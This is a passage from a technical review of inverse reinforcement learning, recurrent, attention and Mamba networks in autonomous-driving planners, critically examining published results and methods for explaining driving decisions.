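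A GRU's gate depends on the previous state, so the network has to finish one step before it can start the next. Mamba's step size depends only on the input, and its update is linear in the state h, so a program can merge two consecutive updates into one. A graphics processor can therefore work on many parts of a long sequence at once during training.

### What a longer sequence costs

| Sequence length | State updates (recurrent, Mamba) | Comparisons (self-attention) |
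|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 225 |
| 150 | 150 | 22,500 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,250,000 |

Doubling the length of the input sequence doubles the computation for a recurrent network or Mamba and quadruples it for self-attention. *DeMo++* (2025), which combines Mamba with a transformer for motion forecasting and planning, presents state-space models as a way to avoid this growth. However, recurrent networks and state-space models must compress all earlier inputs into a state of fixed size, whereas attention can go back to any of them. Both also need their inputs in some order, and the cars at a junction, unlike time steps, have no natural order.

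Three seconds of history at five steps a second is only 15 items, so the growth hardly matters there. It matters more when a network processes camera images or compares hundreds of road users and pieces of map with each other.

Measurements of speed can also mislead. In *Generalizable Trajectory Prediction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Mamba-Graph Architecture*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) support their claim that Mamba is efficient with inference times of 0.018 seconds per 1,000 parameters for Mamba and 0.226 for a transformer. On this measure, a network of 10,000 parameters that takes one second scores 0.1, and one of 100,000 parameters that takes two seconds scores 0.02. The larger network looks five times as efficient even though it takes twice as long, and a planner has to meet a deadline in total time. The comparison also doesn't vary the sequence length.

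### Inside DriveIRL's scorer

DriveIRL uses its sequence network only for the last of the four tasks, scoring candidates. Phan-Minh and colleagues built it from recurrent networks and attention.

1. Each of the six features goes through its own LSTM, which has a hidden state of 20 numbers. Time to collision, for example, arrives as a sequence of values for six points between 0.2 and 4 seconds along the candidate.
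2. A self-attention layer compares the six outputs and adjusts each one in the light of the others.
3. A small feed-forward network, which has no memory, turns each adjusted output into a single number, and tanh brings it between −1 and 1. This is the feature score yᵢ.
4. The reward is the weighted sum r(ξ) = Σ wᵢ·yᵢ, with weights set by training.

Two of the features, largest jerk and largest sideways acceleration, have one entry for the whole trajectory, so their LSTMs run for a single step and make no use of memory. The jerk entry is a row of yes-or-no flags, one for each threshold from 0 to 10 metres per second cubed in steps of 0.5, followed by the value itself.

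The attention layer lets a feature's effect on the reward depend on the situation. A jerk of 4 metres per second cubed is a fault on an empty road but reasonable when it avoids a collision. Without interaction between features, it would lower the reward equally in both cases. The layer also has to compensate for tanh, which lets a feature score fall by at most 2. A very short time to collision can therefore directly lower the reward by no more than twice that feature's weight. If all six weights were equal, improvements of 0.5 in each of the other five scores would outweigh that drop. Attention can prevent this by lowering the other scores when a collision is near.

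Phan-Minh and colleagues compared this network with several alternatives on 1,000 simulated scenes, with the same features and training objective.

| Scorer | Collision rate | Comfort score | Distance from human |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs with attention | 0.001 | 0.840 | 2.29 m |
| One merged feed-forward network | 0.009 | 0.715 | 3.08 m |
| Separate feed-forward networks, no interaction | 0.018 | 0.784 | 2.39 m |
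| LSTMs with attention, inputs not normalised | 0.003 | 0.817 | 2.50 m |
| LSTMs with attention, no position masking | 0.004 | 0.835 | 2.29 m |

The structure of the network clearly matters, because if two networks were equally safe, ten collisions would split one to nine or more unevenly only about one time in fifty. Which part matters is less clear, because the two feed-forward alternatives lack both the LSTMs and the attention layer. A version with LSTMs and no attention would have separated their effects. The table also shows that similarity to the human driver is a poor guide to safety, since the separate networks drove almost as much like the human as the full scorer did but collided in 18 scenes instead of one.

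The inputs mattered even more. When the team kept the full network but removed time to collision, the planner collided in 55 of the 1,000 scenes. When they removed the feature that joins the planned motion to the past second of driving, the comfort score dropped from 0.840 to 0.697, lower than that of any network in the table.

Motional later replaced the LSTMs with a scorer that Tomov and colleagues describe as two transformers, one that relates each candidate to the scene and one that turns the result into a score. The scorer also receives an encoding of the scene from a network that the team trained to predict other road users and then froze. TreeIRL and the version of DriveIRL in the same tests both use this scorer, so the tests compare ways of generating candidates and don't show whether transformers score them better than LSTMs. The DriveIRL that needed a takeover every 1.43 miles was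 therefore a different network from the one that drove on the Strip in 2022.

### A learned reward for a Mamba predictor

Li and colleagues combined IRL with Mamba to predict where a vehicle will go. A GRU processes the last three seconds of the vehicle's history. A graph attention layer, which is self-attention restricted to linked neighbours, adds information about surrounding vehicles. A Mamba decoder then predicts the future positions one at a time.

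Alongside this predictor, a second network learns a reward from the recorded trajectories by maximum-entropy IRL. The predictor's training loss is

(mean squared position error) − γ ln P(predicted trajectory | reward),

where γ here sets the strength of the second term. The predictor therefore learns to be close to the recorded positions and also to produce motion that earns a high reward. In the basic version, the reward has no role once training ends.

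The team used drone recordings from Germany to train the predictor on urban intersections and test it on roundabouts that were not in the training data. They also trained and tested it on roundabouts alone. The figures are average position errors in metres.

| Version | Intersections, familiar | Roundabouts, familiar | Roundabouts, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.71 | 0.91 | 4.72 |
| Without graph | 0.78 | 1.05 | 4.98 |
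| Without IRL | 0.72 | 1.01 | 8.64 |
| Without either | 0.83 | 1.06 | 7.03 |

Removing the learned reward made almost no difference on familiar intersections but raised the error by 83% on unseen roundabouts. This fits the usual argument that a reward carries over to new conditions better than a copied policy. The final-position error rose from 10.27 to 17.94 metres, about 75%, although Li and colleagues write that it more than doubled.

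Other figures in the study make the result less impressive. An attention-based predictor without IRL, mmTransformer, had an error of 5.36 metres on the unseen roundabouts. The Mamba model did much worse than mmTransformer without the IRL reward and 12% better with it. IRL may therefore have corrected a weakness of this network, and Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that Mamba generalises poorly. Adding the graph layer increased the transfer error from 7.03 to 8.64 metres without IRL but slightly reduced it with IRL, so the value of the reward also depends on the rest of the network.

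Even the full model had a miss rate of 0.94 on the unseen roundabouts, where a miss conventionally means that the forecast ends more than 2 metres from the true position. A constant-acceleration formula that needs no training had an average error of 4.83 metres on the same dataset, hardly more than the full model's 4.72, though the formula's final error was much larger at 16.2 metres. The paper's claim of 2.3 times better generalisation refers to a composite score for one measure, path error. The full model's path error was 2.42 metres, against 2.67 for mmTransformer.

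The predictor failed on highways, with average errors of 638 metres on one dataset and 244 on another, if the units are the same as elsewhere in the paper. Li and colleagues then used the learned reward to train a driving policy by reinforcement learning, which reduced the errors to 291 and 90 metres. They call this comparable to fine-tuning the predictor on highway data, which gave 234 and 99 metres. But a car at 40 metres per second covers 320 metres in eight seconds, so a forecast that it would not move would be wrong by about 160 metres on average. All three methods had larger errors than that on the first dataset. (The paper gives the forecast length both as five seconds and as 40 steps of 0.2 seconds, which would be eight.)

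There is also a problem in how the study estimates the partition function. The method draws samples from the recorded trajectories and should divide each term by the probability that a driver would act that way. Li and colleagues don't know this probability, so they treat it as constant. In the earlier cut-in example, drivers brake gently eight times in ten, brake hard once and hold speed once. With a constant probability, gentle braking enters the sum eight times as heavily as each alternative, and the log-likelihood becomes, up to a constant,

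0.8r₁ + 0.1r₂ + 0.1r₃ − ln(0.8e^{r₁} + 0.1e^{r₂} + 0.1e^{r₃}).

This is highest when all three rewards are equal, so the fit attributes no preference to drivers who plainly have one. The published formula, taken literally, has this flaw, but the difference on unseen roundabouts suggests that the reward term helped in practice, perhaps only by restraining the predictor during training. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the constant with the probabilities of a learned policy in future work.

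The study covers only prediction. Its model does not choose among possible motions for an ego vehicle and is not exposed to the consequences of a choice, so a planner would still need a generator and a scorer for those motions.

### Rewards on a grid, trajectories from Mamba

*Foresight in Motion* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also uses IRL and Mamba to predict the motion of other vehicles, but it keeps using its reward after training. The system works in four stages.

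1. Attention layers combine the vehicles' past motion and the map into a grid of cells seen from above.
2. A small network gives each cell a reward. Maximum-entropy IRL trains it so that a simulated traveller on the grid, who moves from cell to neighbouring cell, visits the same cells as the real vehicle did.
3. The system samples many routes across the grid from the resulting policy. An attention-based decoder turns them into trajectories, and a clustering step reduces these to six.
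4. A Mamba network reads each trajectory forwards and backwards, corrects its positions and gives it a probability.

Exact IRL is tractable on the grid because a state is only a position, without speed or heading, so dynamic programming can cover every cell. According to the supplement to *Foresight in Motion*, the gradient is again demonstrated minus expected, here the number of visits to each cell. Because the reward is defined over positions, it can express where a driver wants to go but not how fast or how smoothly, and the later stages supply the timing.

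Reading backwards is possible because a rough trajectory already exists. If a vehicle is about to turn, the backward pass can use the end of the turn to correct the approach to it. This slightly reduced the final error, from 1.034 to 1.008 metres. All errors in this study are calculated from only the closest of the six forecasts.

Pei and colleagues varied the reward and the network separately, on recordings from the Argoverse dataset of American city driving.

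| Version | Final error | Final error plus confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning stage | 2.185 m | 2.879 |
| Cross-attention in place of IRL | 1.490 m | 2.132 |
| Full model, with IRL | 1.008 m | 1.602 |
| Full model without Mamba | – | 1.682 |

The confidence penalty is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigned to its closest forecast. Replacing IRL with attention worsened the combined measure by 0.53, and removing Mamba worsened it by 0.08, so the reward stage contributed over six times as much as the state-space network. Part of the reward stage's contribution may come from extra guidance in training, since IRL trains the grid directly on the cells the real vehicle crossed and an attention block has no such objective built in.

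The version without a reasoning stage was also a weak baseline. Its average confidence penalty was 0.694, which is (5/6)², the penalty for giving all six forecasts the same probability. The full model's penalty of 0.594 corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.23 for the closest forecast, compared with 0.17 for an equal split. On the separate Argoverse test set, HiVT, a predictor without IRL, had a lower final error than the single-model version of *Foresight in Motion* (1.17 metres against 1.20) but a higher confidence penalty (0.673 against 0.622). A learned reward therefore isn't necessary for accurate forecasts, though it seems to help a model judge which of its forecasts is most likely.

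Other recent systems use Mamba to produce the ego vehicle's trajectory. *DriveMamba* (2026) reports that its smallest model's trajectories are 42% closer to the human's than those of UniAD, an earlier end-to-end system, and 39% closer than those of VAD, another such system. These are open-loop results, which may not reflect how well a model drives. In the same paper's Bench2Drive results, UniAD is closer to the recorded trajectories than VAD but drives worse when it controls the car.

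### The same network with a written reward

*CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2025) trains a planner by reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward. It also trains the same network by imitation, so it isolates the effect of the training objective better than most studies.

CarPlanner is autoregressive, meaning it produces a trajectory one position at a time and uses each position as input for the next. A separate transformer first predicts the other road users' motion. The planner then combines up to five routes with 12 average speeds, giving up to 60 combinations. For each combination, an attention network generates eight positions, one second apart, while the route and average speed stay fixed. The planner then adds hand-written scores for safety, progress and comfort to a learned score and selects the best trajectory. The learned score has less than a third of the weight of the hand-written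 scores. If no trajectory passes the safety check, the car makes an emergency stop.

The reward has two parts. The first is the negative distance from the human's recorded position at each step. The second, which Zhang and colleagues call the quality reward, is −1 for a collision and −1 for leaving the drivable area. Unlike IRL, the method doesn't infer what the driver wanted, but it still needs demonstrations to compute the first part.

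The table gives scores out of 100 in closed-loop nuPlan simulations of 261 scenes, using log replay.

| Network | Training | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPlanner | Reinforcement | Quality reward only | 31.79 |
| CarPlanner | Reinforcement | Distance from human only | 90.44 |
| CarPlanner | Reinforcement | Both | 94.07 |
| CarPlanner | Imitation | Distance from human only | 93.41 |
| CarPlanner | Imitation | Distance, collision and drivable area | 93.32 |
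| Without fixed route and speed | Reinforcement | Both | 86.89 |

With the quality reward alone, the car learned to stay almost still because it started in a safe place and any movement risked a penalty. Changing the objective shifted the score by up to 62 points, whereas fixing the route and speed added about 7. The kind of network seems to matter less than either. PlanTF, which *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes as an attention-based imitation planner without hand-written rules at the end, scored 86.48 on the same scenes. CarPlanner's imitation version, which also uses attention, scored 7 points higher.

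Reinforcement learning itself has only a small advantage over imitation. *Physics-informed Diffusion Mamba Transformer for Real-world Driving* (2026) explains that a nuPlan scene typically scores zero after an at-fault collision or a departure from the road. The 0.66-point difference between the two best versions is therefore smaller than the effect of two failed scenes out of 261. When the planner learned only from the distance to the human, imitation did better.

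Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of reinforcement learning to its use of future rewards. But their discount factor is 0.1 per one-second step, so a collision penalty of −1 two seconds away counts for only −0.01. Training with this discount factor therefore takes little more account of future rewards than imitation does.

The two kinds of training also needed different inputs. Imitation improved from 91.51 to 92.72 when Zhang and colleagues randomly hid the ego vehicle's past motion during training, which stops a network from just continuing what the car was already doing. Hiding it reduced the reinforcement-learning score from 94.07 to 89.51. They conclude that reinforcement learning already avoids this shortcut, but their measurements also show that hiding the past made it much harder for the network to estimate future rewards, which could explain the drop by itself. Whichever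 explanation is right, comparing the two objectives under identical settings would have favoured one of them. With neither version's past motion hidden, the gap would have been 2.56 points instead of 0.66.

When the simulated traffic reacted to the ego vehicle, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 91.64, slightly above CarPlanner's 91.1. This ranking may not hold in real traffic, since *nuPlan-R* found that rule-based planners lost their advantages when more realistic drivers replaced nuPlan's simple reactive ones.

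Zhang and colleagues also trained CarPlanner with a predictor in which other road users respond to the ego vehicle, and its score fell from 94.07 to 91.03. In one scene, the planner drove forward and hit pedestrians because it had learned to drive as if they would give way.

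## Whether these networks make driving decisions explainable

Zhang and colleagues attributed CarPlanner's simulated collision with pedestrians to its learned expectation that the pedestrians would give way. People want such explanations for different reasons. An engineer reviewing a planner wants to see what its objective rewards and by how much. A crash investigator wants to trace one choice to its causes. A safety team wants to know in advance where the planner will fail. A planner can meet one of these needs without meeting another. In the first cut-in example, the weight w = 5 was easy to read, but an engineer could still have failed to foresee the contact it led to.

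### Testing an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Suppose a car brakes, and its display gives a pedestrian at the kerb as the reason. To test the explanation, an engineer can remove the pedestrian from the recorded input and run the planner again. If the car drives on, the pedestrian was a cause. If it still brakes, the planner may have been responding only to brake lights ahead, or the pedestrian and the lights may each have been enough to cause braking. To tell these cases apart, the engineer also has to remove the brake lights, first alone and then together with the pedestrian.

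An engineer can apply the same method inside the network by replacing one internal number with its average over many scenes and measuring how much the output changes. Both kinds of test can mislead if the change produces something the network did not encounter in training. For example, if the pedestrian is replaced with a blurred hole, the output may change because of the hole rather than the pedestrian's absence. A good test therefore includes a control, a change of similar size that should not affect the output.

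### Weights and feature scores

A weighted sum of features passes these tests by construction. In the earlier table of three responses, with weights of 2 on discomfort and closeness, the gentle brake has a reward of −4 and holding speed has −6. The gentle brake leads by 2 because it gains 4 for leaving more room and loses 2 for being less comfortable. If holding speed had a closeness of 2 instead of 3, the two responses would tie, as this breakdown implies.

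A readable reward can also help engineers predict failures. With w = 5, the planner always chooses light braking, which uses up 8 metres of the gap at that difference in speed. An engineer can therefore calculate that the car will hit anything that cuts in less than 8 metres ahead.

However, the breakdown covers only the scoring. The urban planner of Huang, Liu and colleagues has readable weights, but it calculates its features from a neural network's forecasts. If a forecast is wrong, the breakdown still shows accurately how the planner scored its choice, but that score is based on the wrong gap between vehicles. The weights may also differ from what the drivers wanted, because several reward functions can fit the same driving record.

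DriveIRL's reward is also a weighted sum of six feature scores, and Phan-Minh and colleagues list relatively interpretable features among the planner's benefits. But an attention layer mixes the features before the network scores them, so the scores' labels no longer identify what lowered the reward. Suppose 1 stands for a bad value and 0 for a good one, and a candidate holds its speed towards a stopped car. Its time-to-collision entry is 1 and its jerk entry is 0. If the attention layer builds the adjusted jerk entry from 30% jerk and 70% time to collision, that entry becomes 0.7, and the jerk score drops even though the motion is smooth.

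The version with a separate network for each feature would keep the labels accurate, because its jerk score, for example, could depend only on jerk data. It collided far more often than the full scorer, but it also lacked the LSTMs, so it is unclear how much separating the features contributed to the extra collisions.

### What removing a feature shows

Phan-Minh and colleagues also measured the importance of each feature by leaving it out. The results come from the same 1,000 simulated scenes.

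| Feature removed | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 |
| Time to collision | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.790 |
| Distance and speed relative to the car ahead | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.817 |
| Largest jerk | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.825 |
| Largest sideways acceleration | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.821 |
| Plan joined to past motion | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.697 |
| Speed relative to the limit | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.809 |

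Time to collision clearly matters most for avoiding collisions, as you would expect from its name, but not every feature's name describes its role so well. For example, removing the "largest jerk" feature hardly affected comfort but nearly doubled tailgating, from 15 scenes to 29.

These results describe the planner's overall behaviour, not any single decision. They also compare different networks, since the team trained each version for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The rise in collisions therefore shows that the other five features could not replace time to collision, but not how much the original network relied on that feature when it braked for a particular car.

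To find that out, an engineer would keep the original scorer and change its input in that one scene. DriveIRL records a time to collision of 4 seconds when it predicts no collision within that time. The engineer could enter this value for every candidate and see whether the planner still braked. The engineer would need to interpret the result with care, because the scorer's training data probably had no example of a stopped car 5 metres ahead with no predicted collision.

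### Attention maps

An attention map shows how heavily a network weights each item in its input, for example by shading the cars in a scene. The network multiplies each weight by a value to get the item's contribution to the output, and the map doesn't show these values. Suppose a car has weight 0.9 and value 0.1, and a pedestrian has weight 0.1 and value 5. The map highlights the car, although the car contributes 0.09 to the output and the pedestrian contributes 0.5.

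Language researchers had already argued about such maps. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights in text-reading networks often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They also found that very different weights could give almost the same predictions. The same could happen in a driving network. If two parked cars have identical values, moving weight from one to the other changes the attention map but not the output.

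Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each example, without changing the rest of the network. They argued that a fair test would be to train a whole network that used different weights and predicted equally well, which proved harder to do. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. On some tasks, though, they found that equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so the learned weights explained little there.

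The two papers partly disagree about what an explanation has to do. An attention map may be enough if the explanation only has to be plausible, but if it has to identify what caused the output, the map needs to be checked. An engineer can do this by deleting the highlighted car from the input and rerunning the planner. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, raise a related objection to saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. These maps don't show what the model has learned to recognise in those parts, and they tend to show only the most prominent of several influences on a driving decision.

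### Turning Mamba's memory into a map

Mamba has no attention weights, but its update rule yields something similar. Starting from an empty state and substituting each update into the next gives

y_t = Σⱼ c_t·exp(a(Δ_{j+1} + … + Δ_t))·b_j·x_j.

The factor in front of x_j is the weight of input j in the output at step t. In the earlier brake-light example, with c_t equal to 1, the weights at the third step are 0.73 for the first step, when the lights were on, 0.09 for the second and 0.10 for the third. A map of these weights correctly highlights the brake lights.

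The map can still be misleading about what the output would have been without the lights. Suppose the state already held 0.5 from an earlier braking. With the lights on, the output at the third step is 0.77, of which 0.73 comes from the lights and 0.04 from the earlier braking. Subtracting the lights' contribution leaves 0.04, but the output without the lights would have been 0.36, because the lights also caused the large step size that erased most of the older memory. A full Mamba network has many such components in several layers, with other operations between them, so no single map covers the whole computation.

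Li and colleagues did not test whether anyone could explain their Mamba predictor's forecasts.

### Probing and steering the hidden state

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's hidden state. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, trained probes on three transformers that forecast the motion of road users. On Waymo recordings, a probe on one of them, RedMotion, identified the speed class with 94.5% accuracy. This shows that the hidden state contains speed information, which is unsurprising because the network receives speed as an input, but not that the forecast depends on it.

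Taş and Wagner therefore also changed the hidden state. They collected states from slow and fast road users, found the main direction in which the two groups differed, and added a multiple of this direction while the network was running. After some refinement, a multiple of −50 lowered the forecast speed by roughly 50%, so the direction affects the output. The method depended heavily on the training data. A straight line explained 97% of the variation in speed for a RedMotion model trained on Waymo recordings, but only 28% for one trained on Argoverse recordings, where the probe was also less accurate.

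These directions are less specific than their labels suggest. The direction from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" lay only 6.8 degrees from the one for acceleration and 10.9 degrees from the one for speed. In a space of 128 dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to 90 degrees apart. Taş and Wagner consider the similarity natural, since vehicles move faster than pedestrians. But an engineer who finds a high value along the "vehicle" direction can't tell whether it reflects a vehicle or something speeding up.

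Sparse autoencoders express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. These features are intended to be more specific, each corresponding to one thing, such as a red light. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied them to a planner that proposes trajectories from a single front camera and scores them. Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which could be used to identify with 98.3% accuracy whether the route went left, right or straight on.

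That accuracy is weak evidence that the features describe the scene, because the planner feeds the route directly into the state that Gagvani and colleagues analysed. They checked this by combining 9,000 images with three routes and two histories of the car's own motion. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the route or history. The remaining two thirds or so came from the route and history alone, although these shares depend on how different the chosen routes and histories were.

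Gagvani and colleagues also changed only the image, and found features that responded to the state of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign. When they increased or decreased individual features, the planned braking, curvature and sideways position changed steadily. Together, these tests link features both to things visible in the scene and to the car's planned motion.

Motzkus and Bernhard studied the layer just before a planner's scoring stage, which has one hidden state for each candidate trajectory. They replaced a feature with its average value and measured how each of the planner's scores changed, such as the scores for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. They report that suppressing features linked to errors improved driving measures without retraining. If this result holds on new scenes, the method could help predict failures as well as explain them, because engineers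 could search for other scenes that activate the same feature.

### Driving models that write down their reasons

Vision-language-action models combine a language model with a driving planner, and many of them write a short explanation before they produce a trajectory. Plain English explanations are the easiest kind to read, but they may not have influenced the driving. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some models produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, and the trajectory does not depend on the text. According to the survey, these models are designed this way because long written reasoning is too slow for driving.

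In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models in which the written reasoning can affect the trajectory. They kept the camera images the same, edited the reasoning, and measured how far the trajectory moved. One edit deleted the reasoning, and another rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They subtracted the effect of merely paraphrasing the text from each result and compared what remained with the effect of blanking the cameras.

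The table gives the average movement of the trajectory as a percentage of the camera effect. The last column gives the share of unedited cases in which the text named a side and the trajectory ended on that side.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
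| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | −1% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's trajectory nearly always ended on the side stated in its text, but changing the stated decision had less effect than deleting the text. The text and trajectory may agree because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which can determine both.

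Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Rewriting its decision had a clear effect, yet its trajectories ended on the stated side slightly less than half the time. Some of these mismatches may come from the measure, because a car that moves half a metre to the left on a road that bends right still ends to the right. But bends should affect "left" and "right" statements about equally, so real half-metre moves should leave the median end points about a metre apart, whereas the measured difference was 0.01 metres.

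Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and driving are weakly coupled. Their comparison with blanked cameras makes the effects look small, because blanking is an extreme change. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the trajectory about 2.1 metres further than the paraphrase did, more than half the width of a typical lane. This model's text can therefore influence its driving considerably, even though the text doesn't reliably describe what the car will do.

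For three of the models, the team also edited the camera images to remove objects that the text had named as relevant, such as a stopped truck. The new text no longer mentioned the missing object, but the new trajectory did not always carry out the manoeuvre that the text described. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Training a model to drive better doesn't necessarily make its written explanations more accurate. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo models on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each explanation fitted the scene. Trajectories often improved even where the explanation stayed the same or got worse.

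Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model to check whether the scene, the stated reason, the stated manoeuvre and the trajectory agreed, and used its output as a reward in training. They report that this raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method and by 18% over training on trajectory error alone. They note that agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can choose its trajectory in some other way and write a matching explanation. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking the agreement between text and trajectory while the car drives, which can catch contradictions but has the same limit.

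### Whether sequence networks deserve the credit

Sequence networks give engineers some help in explaining driving decisions. Attention weights connect identifiable cars and lanes, engineers can divide Mamba's output into contributions from earlier inputs, and shifting a transformer's hidden state in some directions changes its forecasts predictably. These advantages are limited because engineers still have to test the attention and Mamba weights by changing the input, and they can use probes and sparse autoencoders on other kinds of network too.

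There is a stronger case that readability comes from named features and an explicit list of candidates. If DriveIRL used a feed-forward network instead of LSTMs and attention, an engineer could still list the candidates, read each one's time to collision, change that value and rank the candidates again. If it kept the LSTMs and attention but took raw camera images as input, the engineer would lose most of this ability. Motional's later transformer scorer moved partly in that direction, because it also receives a scene encoding made up of unnamed numbers. Both studies of sparse features in planners also relied on candidates, because the planners they examined score several trajectories.

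This argument rests on how the designs work, because none of these studies compared how well people understood different networks. Phan-Minh and colleagues varied the architecture but measured only driving performance. A direct test would be to give two planners with different scorers the same features and candidates, show these to engineers, and count how often they correctly predicted each planner's choice in new scenes.

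### What a crash investigator could recover

Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* that consumers and regulators need explanations to judge whether a car's own decision caused an accident. Suppose an automated car hits another car that has just cut in, and the automated car has saved its inputs and all the planner's intermediate results.

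| Design | What the saved data shows | What the investigator still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of named features | Every candidate, its features and the exact contribution of each | Whether a better forecast would have changed the choice |
| DriveIRL | Every candidate, its features and its total reward | Which feature decided the ranking |
| End-to-end planner with a scorer | The proposed trajectories and their scores | What in the camera image affected the scores |
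| Network that outputs one trajectory | The inputs and the trajectory | What caused the trajectory, and whether the network could have produced a safer one |
| Vision-language-action model | The inputs, the trajectory and a written reason | Whether the written reason had any effect |

With DriveIRL or a weighted sum over candidate trajectories, an investigator can locate the fault before explaining any network. If no candidate braked hard enough, the generator was at fault. If a suitable candidate existed but the safety filter removed it, the filter was wrong. If the candidate reached the scorer and lost, the investigator can compare the predicted gap with the real one to see whether the forecast or the reward was wrong. A network that outputs a single trajectory has no candidates to inspect, so the investigator would have to change its inputs one at a time and observe the effect.

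Each of these tests requires the exact version of the software that was driving. Some models choose partly at random, so the investigator also needs the seed, the number that fixes the random choices. Manalu and colleagues compared only runs with the same seed for this reason. Without the seed, an investigator could rerun the model many times and estimate how often it would have made the fatal choice, but could not reproduce the decision.

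## What demonstrations leave undetermined, and how to check a learned reward

An investigator who finds that a safe candidate scored lower than the chosen one still has to decide whether the reward was wrong. Recorded driving may not be enough to decide this, because two rewards that fit it equally well can lead to different choices in a new scene.

In the earlier example with three responses to a cut-in, the gentle brake scores highest whenever the discomfort weight is between half and twice the closeness weight. This range includes a "cautious" reward, with weights of 1.2 on discomfort and 2 on closeness, and a "comfort" reward, with weights of 2 and 1.2. In a new scene, another car cuts in so close that the ego vehicle must either brake firmly or accept a very small gap.

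| Scene and response | Discomfort, closeness | Cautious reward | Comfort reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: gentle brake | 1, 1 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Original: hard brake | 3, 0 | −3.6 | −6.0 |
| Original: hold speed | 0, 3 | −6.0 | −3.6 |
| New: firm brake | 3, 1 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| New: light brake | 1, 3 | −7.2 | −5.6 |

In the original scene, both rewards rank gentle braking first and, under the maximum-entropy formula, give it a probability of 0.58, so even a thousand recordings of gentle braking would not distinguish them. In the new scene, the cautious reward selects firm braking, while the comfort reward selects light braking. The driver's other responses in the original scene could distinguish the rewards, because the cautious reward assigns 39% to hard braking and 4% to holding speed, while the comfort reward swaps those percentages. But this works only if the model is right about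 why drivers sometimes depart from their usual response.

### Harmless and harmful differences between rewards

Some differences between rewards don't matter. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every candidate's total, leaves the ranking unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious case in 1999, called potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. When the additions are discounted and summed over T steps, nearly everything cancels, leaving

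γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The second term is the same for all trajectories from the same starting state, and the first shrinks towards zero over a long drive as long as Φ is bounded. The best policies therefore remain the same.

A driving planner, however, optimizes over only a few seconds. Suppose Φ is the gap to the car ahead in metres, γ = 0.99, and each plan covers five seconds in 25 steps. A plan that ends 2 metres further back than another gains about 1.6 more from the shaping term, which could change which plan the planner selects. Two rewards that are equivalent over a long drive may therefore produce different driving when the planner has a short horizon.

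Other differences between rewards change the best policy as soon as the situation changes. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Skalse and others showing that several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. More data from the same roads therefore cannot remove all the ambiguity.

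### Choosing an average reward

A planner needs a single reward even when many fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits, with no assurance that it is the right one. Others choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over the rewards that fit, which can be very conservative. The third group, which Lazzati and Metelli favour, minimises the average loss over all the rewards that fit.

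A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the best policy for the average reward. Deciding which rewards to average over is difficult because the set that fits the demonstrations is unbounded. Lazzati and Metelli prove that restricting every reward to values between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They define a different bounded set that removes this bias and calculate its average, or centroid, exactly.

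For an expert who always takes the best action, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. Under maximum causal entropy, the centroid is ln π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. If a driver brakes gently eight times in ten, brakes hard once and holds speed once, the rewards for these actions are −0.2, −2.3 and −2.3. Adversarial IRL produced the same logarithm in the earlier example, and this reward has the same weakness.

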